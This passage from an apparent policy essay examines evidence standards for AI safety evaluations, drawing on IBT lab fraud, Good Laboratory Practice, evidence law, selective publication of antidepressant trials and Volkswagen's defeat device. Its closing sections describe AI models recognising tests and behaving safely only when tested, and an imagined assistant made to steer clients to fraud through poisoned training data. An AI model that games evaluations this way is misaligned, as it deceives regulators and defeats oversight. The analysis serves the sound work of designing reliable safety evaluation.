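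A federal grand jury indicted IBT's founder, Joseph Calandra, and three colleagues in 1981, in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*. Calandra left the trial for heart surgery. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that in October 1983 a jury convicted the other three, including Wright, of mail fraud, and two of them also of making false statements to the government. The newspaper added that tests by other laboratories had since shown the four products in the case to be safe. An invalid study leaves the regulator knowing about as much as before the test. That is not evidence of danger, but it is a serious problem in itself when the product is already on sale.

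### Good Laboratory Practice

*35 Years of GLP in Germany*, a 2026 history, recounts that inspections of the drug company G.D. Searle also uncovered misconduct, and that hearings in Congress made both the Searle and IBT cases public. The FDA proposed rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 1976, and they took effect in 1979. EPA (1983) announced its own version eleven days after the IBT verdicts. The rules have five main parts, each of which would have made some of the conduct at IBT harder.

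- Scientists must work from a protocol, a written plan approved before the study starts. Any later change needs a reason, a date and a signature. IBT could not have stopped a study four months early, or borrowed another study's control group, without either signing for the change or visibly breaking the plan.
- A named study director answers for the whole study. In the FDA's *Warning Letter* to one laboratory, the agency calls this person "the single point of study control". Smith took his mortality table from one manager and his control group from another.
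- A quality assurance unit, whose members do not work on the study, inspects it in progress and compares the final report with the raw data.
- Staff record raw data promptly, sign and date it, and leave the original entry legible when they correct it. The laboratory then archives everything. Inventing a year of deaths afterwards becomes much more laborious, though still possible.
- Government inspectors may audit a finished study. The FDA tells them to accompany staff who fetch the data, if possible, so that they can see how the archive really works. If a laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application.

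The last of these is a true rule of admissibility, which is rare in agencies that otherwise read almost anything.

A dishonest laboratory can also fake its quality audits. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a case in which a draft report already contained a signed statement that audits had taken place on particular dates. When the FDA asked for the audits, the laboratory could produce only one, and it had a different date. Thirty other studies had no record of the audits mentioned in their reports. A separate quality unit can catch mistakes and cheating by one employee, but if management is cheating, only an outsider with a right to see the files is likely to find out.

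GLP also does little to prevent bad study design. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, a critique prompted by the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, objects that GLP "specifies nothing about the quality of the research design". A laboratory can follow every rule while using an outdated method that would miss the harm. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, a defence of the rules, replies that regulators know how well the required test methods work because many laboratories have tested them in validation programmes. It adds that complete raw data lets an agency reach its own conclusions. This is a fair answer for established toxicity tests, but it helps much less with AI, where companies often write their own tests and few of those tests have been through similar validation.

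Record-keeping also costs money. In the FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, the president of a large laboratory estimates that the cost of a long-term rat study had risen from $80,000 to about $250,000 in three years, and blames GLP for half the increase, or about $85,000 per study. An automated AI test should be cheaper to document, since the software that runs it can write most of the records.

### What courts require of a record

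Courts approach provenance through several rules. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must authenticate an item by offering enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. The bar is low, and an item can meet it even if its contents are false. Smith's mortality data, for example, would be authentic if a prosecutor offered it as the data IBT sent to Canada.

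Rule 901(b)(9), which provides one way to authenticate a machine's output, blurs this distinction because it requires the party to describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) examines 19 federal opinions that discuss the provision, nearly all about phones, computers and similar devices. In one, a Mississippi court held that data on a delivery truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. An AI regulator would do better to ask separately whether the transcripts came from the stated model on the stated date, which is a matter of authentication, and whether the test measures anything useful, which belongs with the requirements of Rule 702.

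Since 2017, a party has been able to use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of an authenticating witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes (explained below). The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Even an unchallenged certificate settles only authenticity, so the opponent can still argue that the contents are hearsay or wrong.

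The chain of custody is the record of who held an item, in order, and what they did with it. It matters most for things that are easy to swap or alter, such as a bag of white powder or a text file. Courts do not require a perfect chain. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that gaps normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility.

A record may be authentic and still be hearsay. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, admits it if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time of the event it records, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows that the circumstances make it untrustworthy. A firm that uses its payroll records to pay staff, for example, has good reason to keep them accurate.

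*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) set the classic limit on an earlier version of this exception. A train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts on Christmas night in 1940. Two days later the engineer gave a statement to a railway official and a state representative, and he died before the trial. The railway offered the statement as a business record because it routinely investigated accidents, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Justice Douglas wrote that the primary utility of such reports "is in litigating, not in railroading". If routine were enough, any company could make its own account of events admissible by routinely writing it down.

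The transcripts that a developer's software saves automatically are close to a payroll, particularly if the developer's engineers use them to find faults in the model. The summary that the developer writes for a regulator is closer to the dead engineer's statement. An internal message about the same result, sent before anyone thought of publication, might deserve more weight than either the summary or the system card. But a regulator need not exclude the summary, because anyone with the transcripts can check it against them, whereas nobody could question the engineer about the statement.

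### The records behind one AI evaluation

Suppose the developer in the earlier example also files the results of an automated test. Its model passed six of 50 laboratory-planning tasks, or 12 percent. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 20 percent. A file that met GLP's standards might contain the following.

| What to fix or keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
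| Model version and settings | A weaker version than the one on sale took the test |
| Safeguards in force | The model failed because a filter blocked it, and users may find a way past the filter |
| Prompts, tools and time limits | Poor instructions or a short deadline hid what the model can do |
| Number of attempts, including abandoned runs | The company reported its most convenient run |
| Full transcripts, with every use of a tool | Nobody can tell inability from a refusal or a software crash |
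| Scoring rules and the grader's version | A lenient or mistaken grader produced the result |
| Changes after a first result, with reasons and dates | The company adjusted the test until the answer was reassuring |

The developer can settle the first three rows, the planned number of attempts, and the scoring rules in a protocol before the test. It has to record the rest as the work proceeds.

How a company counts attempts can greatly change a result. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent succeeded at least once in three tries on 97 percent of tasks, but all three times on only about 34 percent. Both figures fit an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time on each try. A business customer cares about the lower figure, but a safety regulator should usually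 look at the higher one, because someone misusing a model can keep trying and may need only one success.

Repeating the whole test creates a different problem. Take a model whose true pass rate is exactly 20 percent, with the same chance on every task. It would pass six or fewer of the 50 tasks in about one run in ten. If the company ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, it would have a 42 percent chance of being able to report six or fewer. Every transcript in the file would be genuine. (Results that companies never submit are the subject of the next section.)

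Transcripts can also show how a system got its score. Wattamwar and colleagues describe how an agent asked to repair software might copy the fix from the project's public history. They also warn against adjusting a system based on its failures on a test and then reporting its score on the same test.

Changes made after a first result are harder to judge, because many are legitimate. If a grader wrongly marked correct answers as failures, the company should fix the error. But if a team looks for errors only after an alarming score, its results will drift towards reassuring ones even if every correction is right. A report's wording can also become more reassuring. In 1975 an IBT draft called one of Monsanto's PCB products "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager objected, and IBT changed the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". A regulator who has only the final report cannot see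 an edit like that, so the developer should keep the first score, the first draft and the correspondence about any changes.

### Tying a result to a model version

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives the same string. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model. If the developer later gives a regulator a file with the same hash, the regulator knows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published the hash.

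A hash alone does not show that this file was the one tested. Hardware attestation is meant to show that. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. It builds on earlier work that runs AI safety benchmarks in a similar way. A version adapted to the 50 tasks would work roughly as follows.

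1. Before the test, the developer calculates hashes of the model, the safeguards, the prompts, the tasks and the scoring software. It signs the list and places it in a public log.
2. It loads them into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.
3. The processor calculates a combined hash of what has been loaded. It signs this with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and includes a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can reuse an old signature.
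4. An outside verifier checks the signature, the random number and the match with the published list.
5. The test runs inside the sealed area. Before the results leave it, the software hashes the inputs and outputs, adds a time from an independent service and signs the whole bundle.
6. The bundle goes into a log that accepts only additions, so any later deletion or alteration shows.

The regulator can then confirm that the listed model produced these answers under the listed conditions and that nobody edited them afterwards. The timestamp also makes backdating difficult. Prosecutors accused Wright of backdating one IBT report by two years.

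Bicakci says explicitly that the guarantee is narrow. Attestation does not show that a test was well designed. The method also depends on the chip manufacturer's keys and on the absence of undiscovered hardware flaws, and the developer has a conflict of interest if it alone maintains the list of approved versions. Two further gaps matter for safety evidence. The system does not reveal tests that the developer ran elsewhere. A regulator could narrow this gap by keeping the tasks encrypted and releasing a key for each logged run, although the developer could still rehearse on similar tasks. Attesting the test also does not show that the public is using the same model. To show that, the developer would have to attest the live service as well, including filters that run as separate software. Even an exact copy might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

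Hashing does not make false data reliable either. If Smith had hashed his record of invented deaths on the day he finished it, the hash would prove only that nobody had changed the record since.

### Silent updates and runs that do not repeat

Without attestation, an outsider may not know which model produced a harmful answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined case in which a financial advisory firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which can examine the training data and the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The advisory firm has logs and prompts, and reaches a partial explanation. The regulator has only transcripts and the version names that others report.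 It then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so in any further tests it may be testing a different system from the one that did the harm.

They call the missing tool "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between a behaviour and the version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Until it exists, they advise investigators with only outside access to save inputs and outputs with timestamps and to ask the provider for its records early. A regulator with legal powers could order the developer to keep a frozen copy of every version it has tested or released.

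Even a frozen copy of a model may answer the same question differently each time. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and the result may also depend on outside documents, software tools or how the provider routes the request. Failure to reproduce one transcript is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Toxicologists expected individual rats to respond differently, so they compared groups. If a model has a 12 percent chance of passing each of the 50 tasks, about three runs in four will produce between four and eight passes. A repeat with seven passes would support the developer's report, while one with 20 would need an explanation.

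Some evidence will be gone before any investigator arrives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the traces of an AI system by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the processor's working memory go first, followed by the full text presented to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents as well as the user's question. Weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them. A regulator who may need the full text has to require logging before the test or release, because unsaved text is usually lost once the model has answered.

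## Antidepressant trials: the results a regulator is not shown

A company can keep perfect records of every test and still mislead a regulator by filing only the tests that went well. An inspection like the one that exposed IBT would find nothing wrong with those files. The best measurements of this distortion come from medicine, because the FDA required drug companies to submit trials that doctors never read about.

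### Seventy-four trials and their published versions

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers noted whether the FDA had judged it positive on the main outcome the company had named in advance. They then looked for a journal article about the trial, and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one.

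| FDA's judgement | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently successful. The FDA had counted 74 trials, 51% of them positive.

The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Effect size is the gap between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. Missing trials account for more than half of that difference. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The rest came from how the articles reported their results. Eleven articles highlighted a different, favourable result when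 the main outcome had failed, and nine of those left out the failed outcome altogether. The drugs still beat placebo on average, so selection exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or editors had rejected them.

The FDA could see the difference because a company had to register every trial it meant to use to support an application before any results existed, with a protocol that fixed how it would collect and analyse the data. The company then had to report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalysed. A company also generally needs to file an application with the agency before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, so it can hardly run a large trial there in secret. An AI regulator that relies on published system cards is closer to the doctors' position than to the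 FDA's.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of non-positive trials reported transparently had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation of effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. New rules on registering trials (2005) and reporting their results (2007) probably helped. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

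One of the four, vilazodone, shows why the number of trials matters. Journals published two trials of it, both positive, while the FDA had seen seven and judged the other five negative. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a positive result in any one trial. It would get two positive results from two trials about once in 1,600 attempts, but at least two from seven trials about once in 83. The FDA was entitled to approve vilazodone anyway, and did, but it knew to use the second calculation because it had seen all seven trials.

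### Legal duties to produce bad news

Some American statutes require companies to report unfavourable findings without being asked. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must immediately tell the EPA about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The EPA accused DuPont, among other things, of failing for about twenty years to report evidence that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The weakness of such a duty is that the company makes the first judgment about whether its own information is alarming enough to report.

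In criminal cases the duty falls on the prosecutor. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man was killed, but said his companion, Boblit, did the killing. Brady's lawyer asked for Boblit's statements. The prosecutor showed him several, but not the one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and Brady was sentenced to death. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds requested evidence favourable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions removed the need for a request. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended the duty to evidence known only to the police and required courts to weigh the withheld items together instead of one by one.

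No court has applied *Brady* to an AI developer. The Court was protecting individuals from the state, whereas here the state would be asking for the evidence. But a developer controls the investigation, as a prosecutor does, and three parts of the doctrine would transfer well. Good faith would not excuse an omission, a finding known only to one team would count as known to the company, and several minor omissions could add up to a serious one. The doctrine's main defect would also transfer, which is that prosecutors decide for themselves what is material and the defence may never learn what they left out. A duty on developers would work better if it covered every test for a listed danger, so that nobody at the company had to decide which results were important.

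Private parties in American civil cases must disclose much less. Under the federal rules, they must disclose the material they may use to support their own case without being asked, but the other side has to request the rest. Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the completeness rule, gives some protection against selective quotation. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. Since 2023, it may do so even over a hearsay objection.

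Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe an omission that such a rule could correct. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and was within the plausible margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A regulator could require both sets of scores together. The experts' scores were already public in this case, but a regulator cannot ask for missing results from a test it does not know about.

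Redactions raise the same problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, published a risk report that left out some supporting context without marking the individual omissions. The paper recommends that developers have narrow redaction rights and that evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic records for litigation but lost them because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may draw an adverse inference, or tell the jury to draw one, only after finding that the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the information. The drafters reasoned that a careless party may just as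 easily have lost evidence that would have helped it. In Epic Games's antitrust case against Google, many employees' chats had disappeared after 24 hours because nobody had switched on the history. In 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic.

A regulator will rarely be able to prove that a developer got rid of its test logs on purpose, but it may not need to. If the law requires the developer to keep the logs, the regulator can refuse to count a result whose logs are gone, whatever the reason, which would leave the safety claim unproven. The EPA did something similar when it presumed that IBT studies needed replacing unless the manufacturer audited them. The regulator should still want some evidence of intent before concluding that the lost logs showed danger.

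### How scepticism can draw out the evidence

Economists have asked whether a decision-maker needs any of these duties. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what to show a buyer or a regulator. The party may conceal facts or describe them vaguely, but it cannot lie. He proved that if disclosure costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the party discloses everything relevant.

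Suppose, for example, that a test gives each model a danger grade from one (safest) to five, each equally likely. The regulator imposes safeguards in proportion to the grade it expects. The company knows the grade, can prove it or stay silent, and wants the lightest safeguards.

1. If every company stayed silent, the regulator would expect the average grade, three. Companies with a one or a two would therefore reveal it.
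2. Silence would then come only from grades three to five, which average four, so companies with a three would reveal it too.
3. The remaining silent companies would average 4.5, so companies with a four would speak up.
4. Only fives would be left, and the regulator could treat silence as proof of a five.

The regulator does not need to order the company to disclose anything if it assumes the worst about whatever the company leaves out. This is the most extreme application of Lord Mansfield's maxim.

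The argument depends on the regulator knowing that the company has a grade to reveal. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that only half of companies run the test, and the rest cannot prove that they didn't. Companies with grades one to three still reveal them. The silent companies are now the untested ones, whose models average three, and those hiding a four or a five. Together their models average about 3.4, so a company with a four benefits from staying silent, and a company with a five benefits more.

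Disclosure may also have drawbacks, such as revealing trade secrets or giving dangerous hints to the public. If disclosing is as bad for a company as 1.25 extra grades of safeguards, companies with a three will stay silent along with the fours and fives. The regulator will then treat all of them as fours, which is too strict for the threes and too lenient for the fives.

| Regulator's situation | Grades that companies reveal | Grade the regulator assumes from silence |
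|---|---|---|
| Knows the company ran the test; disclosure is free | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 90% of companies ran it; disclosure is free | 1 to 4 | 4.3 |
| 50% of companies ran it; disclosure is free | 1 to 3 | 3.4 |
| Knows the company ran it; disclosure costs 1.25 grades | 1 and 2 | 4 |

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision-maker who does not know enough to be properly sceptical. Competition between parties with opposed interests can help, because one side has a reason to reveal what the other hides. For AI, that would require a critic with access to the facts. But more sources of information do not always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, each party may reveal less if it expects others to disclose, and this can leave the decision-maker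 worse off.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the data. The seller shows the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. A regulator could read a long system card this way, but only if it knows how many tests the company ran. If the company ran fifty and describes ten, the other forty are probably no more reassuring than the least reassuring of the ten.

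### Selective reporting of AI results

Developers publish a good deal of safety evidence. *Silent Updates* (2026) found quantitative safety results from seven of nine providers, and the system card for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long. But it is unclear what other tests the companies ran.

The clearest evidence that developers select which results to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models and their votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

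To test how much a second attempt helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap could only be due to chance, and a company allowed to discard the lower score always benefits from it. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this, and it does not affect the arithmetic. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

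In a test for dangerous abilities, the company would instead report only the lowest score, as in the earlier example of five runs. Singh and colleagues do not show that any developer has hidden an alarming safety result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard mentioned earlier, describes selective reporting in tests of general ability as a practice that might later spread to safety tests.

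Picking out the best result can mislead even when every result is disclosed. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 public benchmarks and estimated that luck had raised the top model's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the data could not distinguish the top model from at least one rival. A statistician can correct for this luck because the leaderboards show every entrant, but cannot do the same for a company's private tests without knowing how many there were.

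Developers can also be selective in their choice of scoring method. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI gave a score of 59% on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as for an earlier model, o1. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, used a harder version that requires all the correct answers, o3 scored the 44% mentioned earlier and o1 scored 35%. As Reed and colleagues note, SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so this is not evidence of concealment. But a reader of the report would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies the software built around models, also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding.

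STREAM addresses some of these choices. Its 28 criteria cover, among other things, whether the developer set its thresholds before running the test and what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including the one on what would disprove the conclusion.

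The standard is used to grade each test that a report contains, but its checklist does not require a list of all the tests the company ran. A developer could describe four reassuring tests perfectly, leave out a fifth, and still get full marks. California's SB 53, which a later section covers, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone would have to know about the fifth test to complain about its omission.

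### A register of planned tests

The remedy in medicine was preregistration, which means recording a study's plan before anyone sees the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Several proposals would introduce it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public, verifiable plan that states the intended claims and the rules for including or excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can vary the model, prompts and sampling settings until they get the result they want, sometimes without realising it. *Reproducibility* (2025) favours making preregistration mandatory for AI research, but notes that it can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress.

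These proposals are mostly about research. A register for regulators, modelled on the FDA's, might work as follows.

1. Before a test for a listed danger, the developer files the model version, the scoring rule, the number of runs, and the score that would change its conclusion. The regulator can keep this confidential.
2. By a fixed date, the developer files the result or explains why it stopped the test.
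3. Whenever it claims that a model is safe in some respect, it lists every registered test on that subject.
4. If a result is missing without a good explanation, the regulator assumes that it was unfavourable.

The last step is now justified, because the regulator knows the test exists. The register would move it from the third row of the table above to the first.

Registration is harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials because AI tests are quick, cheap and easy to hide. A drug company cannot secretly try a pill on 400 patients to find out whether a trial is worth registering, but a developer can quickly run 400 questions and register the test only if it likes the answers. Engineers may also run thousands of informal checks a day, and requiring a form for each would produce more paperwork than the regulator could review. A developer could instead have its software automatically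 log every run on tasks related to a listed danger, and fill in forms only for tests it may later cite. The regulator would inspect the log periodically. That would catch most casual selection of results, though a company determined to cheat could still try out tests first on a computer outside the logging system.

### When disclosure discourages testing

A company that must disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability makes this worse. A developer that investigates a risk can cite its diligence in court, but it also creates evidence that its model caused the harm and that it knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. This is especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

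The grading example supports the objection. When half of companies test and may hide the results, a company that tests can reveal a good grade and conceal a bad one. It can expect the regulator to treat it, on average, as a 2.6, which is better than the 3.4 it would get without testing. Being allowed to hide results therefore gives it a reason to test. If the law instead requires companies to disclose every result but does not require them to test, the regulator can infer that a silent company has no result and assumes the average grade of three. A company that tests can also expect a three on average, so it gains nothing from testing, yet it pays for the work and creates documents that someone may use against it.

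A disclosure duty should therefore come with a duty to test, or with a rule that treats every untested model as a five. Under that rule, a company could expect a three if it tested and would certainly get a five if it did not. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone after failing to investigate or to hire independent investigators, but this would probably not be enough. The law must also require developers to investigate, and give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly.

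A duty to run specified tests cannot make engineers write candidly about what went wrong, so some lawyers would protect internal reviews from disclosure. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court refused to give a patient's family the minutes of staff meetings about the patient's death, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other freely if lawyers could read what they said. Other courts have been reluctant to extend this "self-critical analysis" privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a ship's routine safety reviews from disclosure to an injured seaman. The court thought companies had enough other reasons to conduct such reviews, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

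A broad privilege may lead companies to label everything a review. In 2006 a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had involved lawyers and made unfounded claims of privilege to keep damaging research secret. Congress gave hospitals a narrower privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations, but a court can still obtain the patient's medical records.

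Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence protects repairs in a similarly limited way. If a company makes its product safer after an injury, the injured person cannot use the change to prove negligence or a defect. A court may still admit evidence of the change for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the company denies it. The drafters did not want fear of a lawsuit to discourage repairs. A developer that strengthened its filter after someone got past it and caused harm could probably rely on the rule in court.

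A regulator still needs to know about the new filter, because earlier test results may no longer apply to the product and five emergency repairs in a month would suggest a deeper fault. Rule 407 limits what a party may use a repair to prove, but it does not entitle the company to keep the repair secret from a regulator.

A law on AI testing could follow the same pattern. Developers would give the regulator all test results, logs and records of repairs. If they did so on time, private plaintiffs could not use the engineers' written criticism of their own work, though they could still obtain the underlying transcripts. A company that withheld results would lose this protection. The protection would make it harder for people injured by a model to prove their claims, because an engineer's frank memo is often the best evidence of what a company knew.

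## Volkswagen: a test the product recognised

A developer could register every planned test and keep every transcript, and the results would still mislead a regulator if the model behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that did this. The cars passed the official emissions test, so nobody had to invent data as IBT's staff had done.

### The road tests and the admission

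The main American emissions test takes place on rollers, which let a car's wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a published sequence of speeds for about half an hour while instruments collect the exhaust. The fixed conditions make comparisons between cars fair but also make the test easy to recognise.

The EPA explained in its notice of violation to Volkswagen that the cars' software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time to detect emissions tests. During a test, the emissions controls ran in full. In normal driving, the software switched to settings that made them less effective. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at up to 40 times the standard. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law, which prohibits it.

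The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, funded the research that exposed the problem. It had wanted to show European legislators that low-emission diesel cars were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the council gave the centre about $69,000 for the work.

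Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the official test as well, at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. The report identified the cars only by letter, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) named the two with high emissions as Volkswagens.

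| Car | Nitrogen oxides in CARB's laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The team had checked the cars for fault codes and compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's. Each road test also began with a warm engine, which should have made the exhaust cleaner. Even so, Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. On the long trip the Passat met the standard on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so a defender of the company could have blamed hills or driving style.

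Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. CARB tested repaired cars, found only a limited improvement, and widened its tests. None of the company's explanations fitted the results. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen admitted the truth only when it became clear that the EPA and CARB would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. On 3 September 2015 its engineers told CARB about the defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests.

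Volkswagen needed the agencies' approval to sell the next year's cars. An unexplained discrepancy therefore counted against the company, and the agencies did not have to work out how the software operated. For the cars already on the road, the same discrepancy had led to little more than an ineffective recall. Almost sixteen months passed between the university's report and Volkswagen's admission.

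CARB's laboratory results would have met almost every demand for provenance described so far. They came from a government laboratory, repeated runs gave similar figures, and an auditor would have found that the report matched the raw data. But the records could not show that a car with clean exhaust on rollers would also have clean exhaust on the road. In the terms of Rule 702, a reliable method had not been reliably applied to the facts.

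Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the test. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it, so a developer could submit misleading results in good faith. The lack of intent matters a great deal for blame, but it does not make the results better evidence.

### How much a recognised test proves

The likelihood ratio, used earlier to combine warnings about a model, can also measure how much weight a pass loses as evidence when the model recognises the test. The numbers in this example are invented.

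Suppose that 20% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 19 in favour of safety. Out of 1,000 such models, 760 of the 800 safe ones pass, and so do 10 of the 200 dangerous ones. For a regulator, a pass therefore lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 10 in 770, or about 1.3%.

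Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten and behaves safely when it does. Of the 200 dangerous models, 180 recognise the test and pass, and one of the remaining 20 passes anyway. That makes 181 dangerous models among 941 passes, or about 19%. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 1.05, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | How often it passes | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
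|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 1.3% |
| 10% of the time | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% of the time | 52.5% | 12% |
| 90% of the time | 90.5% | 19% |

Even if a dangerous model recognises the test only one time in ten, the risk that remains after a pass is nearly three times as high as if it never did.

Repeating the test helps very little. In the nine-in-ten case, five passes in a row would lower the chance of danger only to about 16%, and that assumes each test has an independent chance of fooling the model. If the model recognises the test by its format, it will probably recognise all five.

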